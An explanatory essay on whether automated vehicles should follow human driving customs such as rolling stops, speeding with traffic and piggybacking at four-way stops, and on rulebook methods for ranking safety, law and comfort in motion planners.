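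In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of an American residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows down, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family reasonably takes this as an offer to let them cross. When they start to cross, the car moves off and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologizes for the car.

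The car's first mistake was missing the wave, which caused a delay of a few seconds. Its second was starting to move after the family had accepted its offer to let them cross, which could have injured someone. The second mistake is easier to prevent, because the software doesn't have to understand gestures. A vehicle that has stopped near people waiting to cross can stay still until they have crossed or moved away from the kerb.

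Four-way stops, where every road has a stop sign, cause similar trouble. Drivers should cross in order of arrival, but they often have to judge from small movements who will go next. Brown filmed self-driving cars in the United States and told Stockholm University that the cars stop, wait and take a very long time to decide. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and stop again, which leaves the human driver unsure what they will do.

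These studies show how misunderstandings arise but not how often. Enthusiasts are more likely to upload strange encounters than uneventful ones, and the researchers searched their own recordings for moments when something went wrong. The software has also changed since the 2023 study. Still, Pelikan writes that "in human interaction, there is no 'time-out mode,'" and the recordings are good evidence that a vehicle in doubt cannot always stop safely.

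Some customs may appeal to engineers because they are easy to program. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers working with Nissan describe a practice at four-way stops that they call piggybacking. Suppose a blue car arrives before a yellow one, but a red car crossing the junction blocks only the blue car's path. The yellow car crosses alongside the red one, ahead of its turn. The blue car's driver rarely minds, because the blue car could not have moved anyway.

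Nissan's engineers were eager to program piggybacking, partly because their software already tracked the order of arrival. At the time, the system was far from able to handle the waving that pedestrians and drivers use to settle who goes first. The researchers instead developed a strip of lights that shows pedestrians what the vehicle is about to do, though it doesn't help the system interpret pedestrians' behavior.

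### Tesla's rolling stops

According to CBS News, the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state highway safety offices, knows of no state where a rolling stop is legal. In October 2020, Tesla nevertheless released a test version of its Full Self-Driving system that was designed to perform rolling stops. Despite the system's name, a human driver had to watch the road, so these were not automated vehicles, but the case shows what can happen when a company programs an illegal custom.

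Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), its notice to the American vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, lists the conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road at the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or lower. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

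NHTSA discussed the feature with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022, and the next day Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. Owners did not have to take them to a garage, because Tesla could disable the feature with an over-the-air software update.

The software had worked as Tesla intended, but that was no defence. NHTSA noted that federal law bans the sale of vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe" (Insurance Journal, 2022). In its recall letter, NHTSA described the danger as an increased risk of a crash. Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk replied that there had been no safety issues, because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and no cars or pedestrians were present.

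Musk had a point about the cars' speed. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in less than two metres, so it could avoid almost anyone it detected. The danger was to people it failed to detect. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths, but it had first released the feature to a limited group of testers, so the lack of crashes is weak evidence that the feature was safe.

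4brad's blog post *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* called the decision a surprisingly bold use of regulatory power and probably a terrible idea. According to VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11467542*, one owner complained that other drivers now honked at his car and passed it aggressively. He thought the full stops made the car less safe. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a stop sign might indeed hit it from behind, but that driver has to stop at the same sign and so has little excuse for approaching it fast.

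A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same system under pressure from NHTSA. Fortune (2023) reported that the problems included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits.

### Speeding with the traffic

British police guidance allows drivers a margin of 10 per cent plus 2 mph above the speed limit before enforcement, which comes to 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a motorway. In their 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether automated vehicles should ever be allowed to use this margin. Of the 123 respondents who addressed the question, about 60 said never. A similar number would allow it in limited cases, and nobody wanted vehicles to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads.

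The motoring organisation RAC asked 2,201 motorists about three reasons for using the margin. Eighty-five per cent supported speeding for safety, for instance to complete an overtaking manoeuvre and avoid a collision. Seventy-five per cent supported it to avoid braking sharply at the start of a lower limit, and 68 per cent to keep traffic flowing. Each question mentioned a benefit of speeding but no danger, so the poll probably overstates support.

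Opponents objected that the margin police allow above the speed limit is not permission to speed. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety said that the margin exists because measuring equipment is imperfect and police concentrate on serious offences. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, added that it allows for inaccurate old speedometers and brief lapses of attention, neither of which should affect an automated vehicle. Such a vehicle can also read a lower limit from a map and slow down in advance, so it has little need to brake sharply.

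The argument that automated vehicles should sometimes exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic is harder to dismiss. Transport Canada, a government department, told the Commissions that differences in speed between vehicles travelling in the same direction can be a significant factor in collisions. It thought that letting automated vehicles exceed the limit by perhaps 5 to 10 km/h was arguably reasonable in mixed traffic. The insurer Zurich pointed to the A9, where safety improved after the speed limit for heavy lorries rose from 40 to 50 mph.

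On the other side, John Parkin, another transport professor, argued that higher speed always increases the risk to others, because it leaves less time to react and makes any collision more violent. Tennant and colleagues cite an evaluation in which British speed cameras reduced crashes causing death or serious injury by more than a third. They also cite an estimate, based on British trials, that in-car devices that prevented virtually all speeding could halve fatal accidents.

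None of this evidence measures the effect of one law-abiding vehicle among speeding drivers. The figures on cameras and speed-limiting devices show the effect of many drivers slowing down together. On the A9, the authorities changed the legal limit for lorries, and that example supports bringing the limits for different vehicles closer together rather than ignoring them.

In towns, stopping distance is a reason to keep to the speed limit. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². At 30 mph the car stops just short of her, but at 35 mph it hits her at nearly 20 mph. If the car keeps to 30, a driver behind who would rather do 35 loses a little time and may get angry.

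The case for keeping to the speed limit is less clear on a motorway, where there are no pedestrians and a slow vehicle makes others brake or change lanes. But a driver doing 79 mph who is 60 metres behind a vehicle doing 70 has about 15 seconds to respond before reaching it, and the slower vehicle can keep to the left lane. It would also not be unusual, since more than half of cars on British motorways keep to the limit in free-flowing traffic. Volvo has said that its automated vehicles will stay within speed limits by design. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), the company's head of product strategy suggests, as a hope rather than a finding, that their calm driving could improve other people's behaviour.

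### Waymo's more assertive driving

San Francisco residents used to know Waymo's robotaxis as cars that always let others go first. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that overly passive vehicles become disruptive and that the change was necessary to expand the service in such a busy city.

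People inside and outside the cars see the change differently. One regular passenger had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, but told Bindley that the robotaxis now manoeuvre as well as a human taxi driver. A pedestrian on a crosswalk said that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, much like the piggybacking drivers Nissan's researchers had watched.

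Bindley's examples do not show how common such behaviour is, and not all of it was intentional. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through an intersection, but the company says it designs its cars to stop fully.

Programming a vehicle to be courteous can also make it break the law by accident. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then drove on because they calculated that they were in the bus's way. No collisions resulted, and Waymo corrected the software so that keeping out of a bus's way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

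### Who pays for a custom?

Drivers' customs often disadvantage people outside cars. Himmelreich's article for the World Economic Forum mentions research in Portland, where twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones before they could cross, and Black pedestrians waited a third longer. Tennant and colleagues report that in some places people in expensive cars are less likely to give way, and that pedestrians hurry over crossings even when they have the right of way. A vehicle that learned to yield by imitating human drivers could learn these habits too.

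Charles Fox, the game theory researcher, warned the Law Commissions that age, gender and even skin colour might help software predict whether a pedestrian will step out. Using these traits could prevent some collisions, but it could also make a vehicle give way more readily to some people than to others because of how they look.

Habits of yielding can also change what people think the rules are. Tennant and colleagues quote the historian Peter Norton, who found that most American pedestrians in the early twentieth century let cars go first out of "practical necessity". This habit then supported the claim that pedestrians did not belong in the street. Large robotaxi fleets could have a similar effect at crosswalks. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarizes a journalist's account of more than a dozen Waymos that drove past when he tried to use a marked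 crosswalk near his home. If pedestrians there learned to wait, software trained on later recordings would treat waiting as their normal behavior.

Cyclists have customs of their own, which drivers often resent. Tennant and colleagues cite research finding that cyclists bend the rules partly because they think the roads are unfair to them, while drivers excuse their own offences but regard cyclists as among the least safe road users. A company that studied only drivers would miss the cyclists' view.

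Tennant and colleagues also argue that coding a custom changes it. Human drivers decide case by case whether to let someone in, but a planner needs a threshold, such as a gap of a certain length. Every vehicle in the fleet then applies that threshold, so a flexible custom becomes a fixed rule. Coding can also reduce the differences between law, advice and custom, for instance by turning all three into penalties in a single score. It tends to make driving more uniform from place to place as well. The makers of RSS, the safety model for following distances, say it can be tuned to local practice, but Tennant and colleagues note that it offers few ways to do so.

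These are good reasons for caution, but they do not show that a vehicle should ignore customs. A planner that never lets anyone in also applies a hard rule, one that is less pleasant for other drivers. Turning norms into hard rules can also help people outside cars. Tennant and colleagues point out that software could enforce an exact minimum passing distance, which could protect cyclists from drivers who squeeze past. They mainly call for democratic debate about the new rules, and a company could contribute by publishing which customs its vehicles follow.

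### Predicting a custom without copying it

Companies defend assertive driving by arguing that vehicles are unpredictable when they ignore custom. Raj Rajkumar, who led research on autonomous cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Claims Journal that humans "know when to bend the rules and when to break the rules". The hesitation that Brown filmed at four-way stops supports the companies' argument, because a car that stops, starts and stops again confuses other road users even if it breaks no law.

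A vehicle can anticipate a custom without following it. To drive safely in Pittsburgh, it must be ready for other drivers to make early left turns, but it never has to make one itself. It should also expect other drivers to roll through stop signs and exceed the speed limit. If it anticipates these customs, the remaining argument for following them is that people would be surprised if it didn't. That argument is weak at a stop sign, where drivers know that a car may stop, but stronger at a merge, where a car that doesn't take its turn blocks the lane.

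A custom deserves to be followed if it passes four tests:

- Following it breaks no explicit mandatory rule.
- Anyone who gives up a right or a turn does so by choice.
- It puts no extra risk on people who have no say in the exchange, such as pedestrians and cyclists.
- The vehicle can tell that people nearby expect it, and a wrong guess would cost time and not cause injury.

| Custom | Does it break an explicit rule? | Who bears the cost? | What should the vehicle do? |
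|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns at a merge in Britain | No | Drivers who choose to leave a gap | Take turns where others do |
| Letting an oncoming car turn left first | No | The vehicle's passengers and the drivers behind | Offer the turn only where drivers expect it and nobody is crossing the side street |
| Turning left ahead of oncoming traffic | Yes, unless that traffic gives way | Oncoming drivers, and pedestrians on the side street | Turn only if everyone affected is clearly waiting |
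| Piggybacking at a four-way stop | Yes | Usually nobody | Wait its turn |
| Crossing a double yellow line to queue for a left turn, as drivers do near Ann Arbor, Michigan | Yes | Oncoming drivers | Stay in its lane |
| Rolling through a stop sign | Yes | Anyone the sensors miss | Stop |
| Speeding with the traffic | Yes | Mostly people outside the car | Keep to the limit |

Piggybacking is the hardest case, because it saves time and usually leaves nobody worse off. The objection is that the company would be granting itself an exception to the law, as it would by running a stop sign in the desert. If states allowed a driver to cross whenever the car with priority could not move, automated vehicles could piggyback legally.

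The fourth test means that a vehicle needs local evidence before it adopts a custom. In 2021, the developer Argo AI was testing cars in Munich and six American cities, partly to study how people drive in each. A vehicle that moves from Phoenix to Pittsburgh should be ready to brake for early left turns from its first day, because unnecessary caution there causes only a brief delay. It should not let oncoming drivers turn first until it has evidence that drivers at that junction expect this, and it should stop doing so if the city changes the lights.

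## How can a priority order be written so that a planner can use it?

A company may decide that its vehicles should rank protecting people above the law, and the law above safety advice and custom. A planner cannot apply that decision as it stands, because most trajectories break some rule slightly. Engineers have to define how to score each breach and how to compare the scores.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed specifying an automated vehicle's behavior with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with a violation metric for each rule and a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. They worked at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars owned by the car-parts company Aptiv, and used the method in its cars.

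### Violation metrics

A violation metric scores how badly a trajectory breaks a rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the crudest metric is 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. Under that metric, a car that has to speed up to avoid a collision can't improve its score by slowing down afterwards, because the score is already 1. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

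A rulebook never declares a trajectory unacceptable. If every option is bad, the planner takes the least bad one.

The planner treats trajectory $x$ as at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, $x$ does better on a more important rule. Formally, for every rule $r$ with $r(x) > r(y)$, there must be a higher-ranked rule $r'$ with $r'(x) < r'(y)$, where $r(x)$ measures how badly $x$ breaks rule $r$.

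In the simplest example, a car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle, and the only way around it is to cross a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. This ranking expresses the "harm avoidance first, then law" position from the desert stop sign example.

### Four ways past an obstacle

A more difficult example has an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible trajectories. For simplicity, Censi and colleagues score each trajectory 0 or 1 on each of four rules.

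| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b*: pass close by, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c*: cross the lane boundary and pass with room to spare | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| *d*: cross the boundary and swing out wider | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and unranked against each other. Stopping is then the worst option because the other three all do better on blockage. Trajectory *c* beats *d* because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. But *b* and *c* are incomparable because *b* does worse on clearance, *c* does worse on lane keeping, and they tie on blockage, the only rule ranked above those two. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful because a regulator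 can leave open whatever it doesn't want to control. The car still has to choose an option, so its developer must fill the gap before the planner runs.

Ranking lane keeping above clearance gives the order *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past within its lane. Ranking clearance above lane keeping gives *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the line. Censi and colleagues ran both versions through their planner with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, and the planned paths differed as expected. They measured the clearance violation as how many metres the gap fell short of a target.

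If crossing the line is an offence and the target clearance is only a recommendation, choosing between these rankings means choosing between law and safety advice. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.8 metres wide, and the recommended clearance is 1 metre. If a parked van takes up 1.2 metres of the lane, the car can pass with 50 centimetres of clearance without touching the line. If the van takes up 1.6 metres, the clearance shrinks to 10 centimetres. A car that gives the law absolute priority would still stay in its lane, even if the oncoming lane were empty for half a mile. Putting a rule against collisions at the top of the ranking helps only if the software predicts that the van's door will open.

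Giving clearance absolute priority has the opposite fault. If the van leaves room for a gap of 99 centimetres, the car crosses the line to gain one more centimetre. A more sensible rulebook would split the clearance rule in two, with a minimum gap that increases with speed ranked above lane keeping and the rest of the recommended metre ranked below lane keeping. The minimum gap resembles the minimum following distance that a planner should not shorten to save time.

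Some of the apparent conflict also disappears if the lane-keeping metric reflects the law accurately. Where the law lets a driver cross the line to pass a parked vehicle, a lawful crossing should count as zero violation. The car then leaves the full metre of clearance beside the van under either ranking.

The metric can matter as much as the ranking. Suppose lane keeping ranks first and the van takes up 1.8 metres of the lane, so the car can't pass without crossing the lane line. With a yes-or-no metric, all crossings count equally, so the planner chooses between them by clearance, and the car crosses by 1.1 metres to leave a full metre between itself and the van. If the metric measures how far the car crosses, the planner keeps the crossing to about 10 centimetres, and the car almost touches the van. Measuring the size of a breach is a good idea for speeding, but here it makes the car's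 behaviour worse.

### Ranking blame above impact speed

Censi and colleagues also tested what happens when a car cannot avoid a collision. They made the planner of a research car, a Renault Zoe, register two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead. One was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was driving correctly in the opposite lane. Both were approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop, which was too far even if the other vehicles had been stationary.

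When the planner treated all collisions alike and minimized impact speed, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the planner treated collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than those caused by someone else, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. A simple calculation suggests the car would have been moving at about 4 m/s when it hit that vehicle.

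The car therefore accepted a harder impact to avoid blame, and under a strict ranking it would do so however large the difference in speed. D'Amato and colleagues, whose cars may not endanger one person to protect another, would also keep the car in its lane, but out of respect for the oncoming driver's rights rather than to limit the car's liability, as this ranking was designed to do. The two reasons could lead to different actions if the law of fault did not match what people owe each other. The scenario is somewhat artificial, because a car that could brake at 6 m/s² would have stopped in about 7.5 metres and hit neither vehicle.

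### Adapting a rulebook to a place

Censi and colleagues allow three changes to a rulebook and prove that none of them overturns an existing strict preference between trajectories.

| Operation | What the engineer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority refinement | Ranks two rules that had no ranking | Puts clearance above lane keeping |
| Aggregation | Merges rules of equal rank into one | Adds a penalty for sharp turns to a penalty for changing lane near a junction |
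| Augmentation | Adds a rule below all the others | Adds a comfort rule at the bottom |

Merged rules must be scored so that an improvement in either one improves the combined score, as in a sum with positive weights. In the junction example, where the car had to change lane before a turn and a stationary vehicle was in the way, changing the weight on sharp turns changed the path the planner chose. A rulebook can therefore still use weights, but only between rules of the same rank.

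These operations would let developers start with an international rulebook and add each country's law, such as which side of the road to use. But augmentation puts every new rule at the bottom of the priority order. If the international rulebook already included passenger comfort, a national ban on overtaking near schools would rank below comfort. Developers can avoid this by adding rules in order of importance: protection of people in the international rulebook, then national law, then local custom, and finally the manufacturer's preferences on comfort. If a legislature later passes a new law, developers have to insert it in the middle and recheck every preference it might change.

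nuTonomy's cars, which were running in a limited area, used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and regarded every other priority between groups as open to discussion. In their view, national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

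### Strict ranking or weights?

When every rule has its own rank, a rulebook produces a lexicographic order, in which the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. The usual alternative is a weighted sum. The planner multiplies each violation by a weight, adds the results and picks the trajectory with the lowest total.

Weights can handle the parked van better than either strict ranking. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for crossing the line and 15 points for each metre of missing clearance. Staying in the lane and passing at 50 centimetres then carries a penalty of 7.5 points, so the car stays. Passing at 10 centimetres would carry a penalty of 13.5, so the car crosses the line instead. It crosses whenever the gap would be less than about a third of a metre, roughly as a sensible driver might.

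Weights that work in every scenario are hard to find. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) reviews planning methods and objects that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret, and often require engineers to put quantities such as metres and seconds on a common scale. A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. For example, if three trajectories violate two rules by 0 and 10, 6 and 6, and 10 and 0, no choice of weights selects the middle one, and neither does a strict ranking of the rules. With equal weights, the middle trajectory scores 12 and the others score 10, where lower is better, and unequal weights favour one of the extremes even more.

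Strict ranking is easier to explain than weighting the rules. In Halder and colleagues' main example, a car meets a broken-down vehicle and can take one of five trajectories. One collides, so it is the worst. Two of the other four never return to the lane, including the one that makes the most progress. The best trajectory passes the vehicle almost as quickly and then returns to the lane. An engineer can justify that choice by naming the rule that determined it, without having to defend a weight.

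But strict ranking takes more computation. The standard method finds the smallest violation of the top rule, then searches among the trajectories that achieve it for the smallest violation of the next rule, and so on. With four levels of rules and a final goal such as a short journey, the planner must solve five optimization problems each time it replans.

Halder and colleagues round the rule violations and combine them into a single number. In a decimal version, the planner would round each violation to a whole number from 0 to 9 and write the digits side by side, with the most important rule first. A trajectory that scores 0 on collisions, 3 on lane keeping and 7 on clearance would get 037, while one that scores 1, 0 and 0 would get 100. The planner would choose the trajectory with the lower number, which is decided by the first digit that differs, as in dictionary order. Their method uses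 binary, and a 64-bit number has room for 21 rules with eight levels each, so a rulebook of 200 rules would need longer numbers or merged rules.

### A planner that runs ten times a second

Most engineers who need a fast planner give its rules weights so far apart that they work like a ranking. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) built such a planner at Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics, described in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. It groups its rules into four tiers and, ten times a second, plans the next three seconds of driving.

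| Tier | Rules | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoid collisions; stay within the road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulatory | Speed limits; traffic lights; keeping to the route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Gentle braking, smooth acceleration, gentle cornering | 100 |
| Efficiency | A 1.5-second gap to other road users | 1 |

Two of these choices are questionable. Keeping a safe following distance, which is standard safety advice, ranks below passenger comfort, and keeping to the route has the same weight as stopping at a red light. The rulebook method does not require either choice, and a regulator who saw only the tier names would probably not guess either.

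The weights also determine how violations in different tiers trade off against each other. The planner squares each violation before multiplying it by the weight, so exceeding the speed limit by 10 m/s incurs the same penalty as coming 5 centimetres inside the 3-metre buffer around another road user. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a breach in a higher one. They describe the result as a bias towards the ranking and do not claim to enforce it strictly.

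The engineers tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenarios from Waymo recordings, chosen mainly for their complexity. Half of the calculations took less than about 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds. When they capped the solver at 90 milliseconds and used the best answer found by then, the slowest took 104 milliseconds. The planner's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a replay of the human driver. Two simpler planners scored 91.8 and 91.5 per cent.

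To test whether the ranking mattered, Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same weight. The planner's shortfall against the human driver grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When every tier had the highest weight, the shortfall was 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the differences between the weights, not their size. This is good evidence that ranking helps, though the effect is small. It may be small partly because the score counts a rule as kept whenever it doesn't apply, which leaves little room for improvement.

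Some results were worse than the averages. Compliance with speed limits was 2.3 points lower than the human driver's, and the planner strayed more often onto surfaces where cars should not drive, mostly in the hardest scenarios. It also had no specific term for 12 of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and giving way at crosswalks. Good scores on those rules are weak evidence about the planner, because some of the situations hardly arose.

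Squaring the violations can also let the car break a higher rule slightly to do better on lower ones. Suppose each metre over the line gains the car 20 points on lower rules, and the penalty has weight $w$. With a simple penalty, the planner minimizes $wx - 20x$, where $x$ is the distance over the line, and any weight above 20 keeps the car in its lane. With a squared penalty, the planner minimizes $wx^2 - 20x$, and the best distance is $x = 10/w$. A weight of 100 lets the car cross by 10 centimetres, a weight of 1,000 lets it cross by 1 centimetre, and no finite weight stops it completely. Hajieghrary and colleagues accepted this because squared penalties made their solver more reliable.

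In a later paper, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, the group (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for a well-behaved class of problems, a weighted sum of simple penalties can give exactly the same answer as strict ranking if the weights are suitable. The weights need not be far apart. Engineers commonly use ratios such as 100 to 10 to 1, but nearly equal weights were suitable in nine of eleven kinds of traffic scenario. Where the analysis set a lower limit on the weight for comfort, that limit was about 89, and the common practice supplied only 10. A weight that is too low lets the performance goal override the rule, even if the rule is ranked higher.

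However, no single set of weights stayed valid throughout a simulated episode, and half had failed by the next time the researchers checked. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore recommend using the weighted sum with a monitor, and switching to the slower step-by-step method when the monitor detects a problem. Their monitor caught only some of the failures. Faster computers would probably be a better remedy, since they would let the planner use the step-by-step method every time.

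Even a perfect ranking cannot help if the planner does not look far enough ahead. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, ranked three German motorway rules, putting safe distance first, then no-overtaking signs, then the ban on driving faster than traffic to the left. In their example, a car is halfway past a long lorry when a no-overtaking sign comes within its two-second planning horizon. By then it can neither finish overtaking nor drop back in time, so every trajectory breaks the rule. Huang and colleagues trained software to predict such breaches from signs up to 100 metres away, so that the car can return to the right lane earlier.

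### One chance in ten million

The examples so far treat the outcome of each trajectory as known, but in traffic a planner can only estimate the chance of a collision. Under a strict ranking, tiny differences in risk would then leave the law almost no influence, as at the desert stop sign.

Suppose a car approaches a red light at an apparently empty junction, with another car close behind. The planner estimates a collision risk of three in ten million if it stops and two in ten million if it drives through. Stopping is riskier because the driver behind may not react. If collision risk ranks above traffic law, the car runs the red light. The difference between the two risks is far smaller than the likely error in either estimate, but under a strict ranking it outweighs any breach of a lower rule.

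Philosophers have met the same problem in moral theories with absolute prohibitions. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolute rule against intentionally killing the innocent forbids shooting him if he is unaware of what he is doing, but perhaps not if he is doing it on purpose. Nobody can be sure which is true.

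If the rule forbids even the smallest chance of killing an innocent person, it forbids shooting in practically every such case, however many lives are at stake. The obvious alternative is to apply the rule only if the chance that the person is innocent exceeds a threshold. Smith and Jackson object that thresholds give inconsistent advice about combinations of acts. Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and two skiers on different slopes each have an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The theory permits shooting either one but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8 per cent. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends thresholds by arguing that such a theory is concerned with individuals, so it may consider the risk to each person separately.

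### Acceptable levels of risk

Recent rulebooks use thresholds too. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a risk measure and an acceptable level. The risk measure turns the range of possible violations into one number. It can be the average violation, the worst case, a level that the violation exceeds only with a chosen small probability, or the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. If $\rho$ is the measured risk of a trajectory under a rule and $\gamma$ is the acceptable level, the planner uses

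$$\max(\rho - \gamma,\, 0)$$

as the violation. All risks up to the acceptable level count as zero. With a level of one in a million, both options at the red light tie on collision risk, the traffic code decides, and the car stops.

In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s on a two-lane road, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Whatever the car does, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that one of them stumbles or steps into the road. Others might cross if the car slows down, because they think it is letting them cross.

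| What the car does | Chance of a collision | Speed of impact | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and its lane | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Slows gently | 1% | About 13 m/s | A slight delay |
| Brakes to a stop | 0 | – | Delay and discomfort |
| Keeps its speed but moves 1 metre out of its lane | 0 | – | Breaks the lane-keeping rule |

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every attitude to risk. In the example, the ranking puts avoiding pedestrians first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort at the bottom, unranked against each other. If the company accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting someone, the car drives on. If it accepts less, the car either stops or moves over, depending on how far out of its lane it may go. Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely, although it looks cautious. The car does so if the company considers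 only the worst case and tolerates an impact at 13 m/s but not at 15 m/s.

The probabilities are illustrative, but they show how much the threshold matters. A car that accepted a 0.1 per cent risk of hitting a pedestrian in each such encounter would hit one about once in every thousand. No regulator should allow that, even if the car's priority order puts collision avoidance first.

Even small thresholds can also allow too many collisions, for the reason Smith and Jackson gave. A car that plans three seconds at a time goes through 1,200 planning periods an hour. If the collision risk in each period reached a threshold of one in a million, the car would have about a one in 830 chance of a collision every hour. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would have 12 collisions a day. A regulator should therefore start from an acceptable number of collisions for the whole fleet and work back to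 a limit for each manoeuvre. Considering each pedestrian's risk separately does not avoid the problem, since the same person may meet hundreds of these cars in a week.

Thresholds have two other weaknesses. If every option exceeds the acceptable level of risk, the strict ranking applies again, and a difference of one in ten million can override the law. Below that level, the planner ignores differences in risk that may matter. It would accept a risk of nine in ten million instead of one in ten million just to make the ride smoother. Engineers could correct the second weakness by adding another collision rule with no threshold, ranked below the law but above comfort. The car would then stop at the red light and still choose the safer of two lawful trajectories.

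Wongpiromsarn's *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, from later in 2026, turns the method into an algorithm for choosing how to drive. Once a rule's risk falls below the acceptable level, the planner can stop reducing it and move on to the next rule. If time runs out, the algorithm returns the best answer it has found, with a guaranteed limit on how far that answer is from the best possible one. In the paper's example, a motorway merge, avoiding collisions ranks first, followed by not making the car behind brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. Unlike the Torc planner's ranking, this one puts advice on following distance above comfort.

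### Do people agree on a ranking?

If the public is to set the priorities, as Censi and colleagues want, it matters how much people agree. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) covers 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it. Several people compared the options in pairs and picked the better driving. Helou and colleagues then compared a handwritten rulebook with models trained on these answers.

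Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used these preferences to test a newer rulebook. Its 19 rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so the researchers sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. Avoiding harm comes first, then staying in the proper part of the road, followed by making traffic safer and smoother, making the car predictable, and taking precautions against future danger.

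This ranking matched 80.9 per cent of the crowd's preferences, compared with 78.4 per cent for the earlier rulebook and 82.3 per cent for the best learned model. The typical participant agreed with the crowd's overall verdict about 84 per cent of the time. A fixed ranking written without looking at the answers therefore did nearly as well as an individual person, which suggests that people share many of the same priorities. But Chang and colleagues had to leave out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data, so the result does not show whether people would let a car break a rule to save time. Much of the disagreement about slow cyclists and speed limits is over that question.

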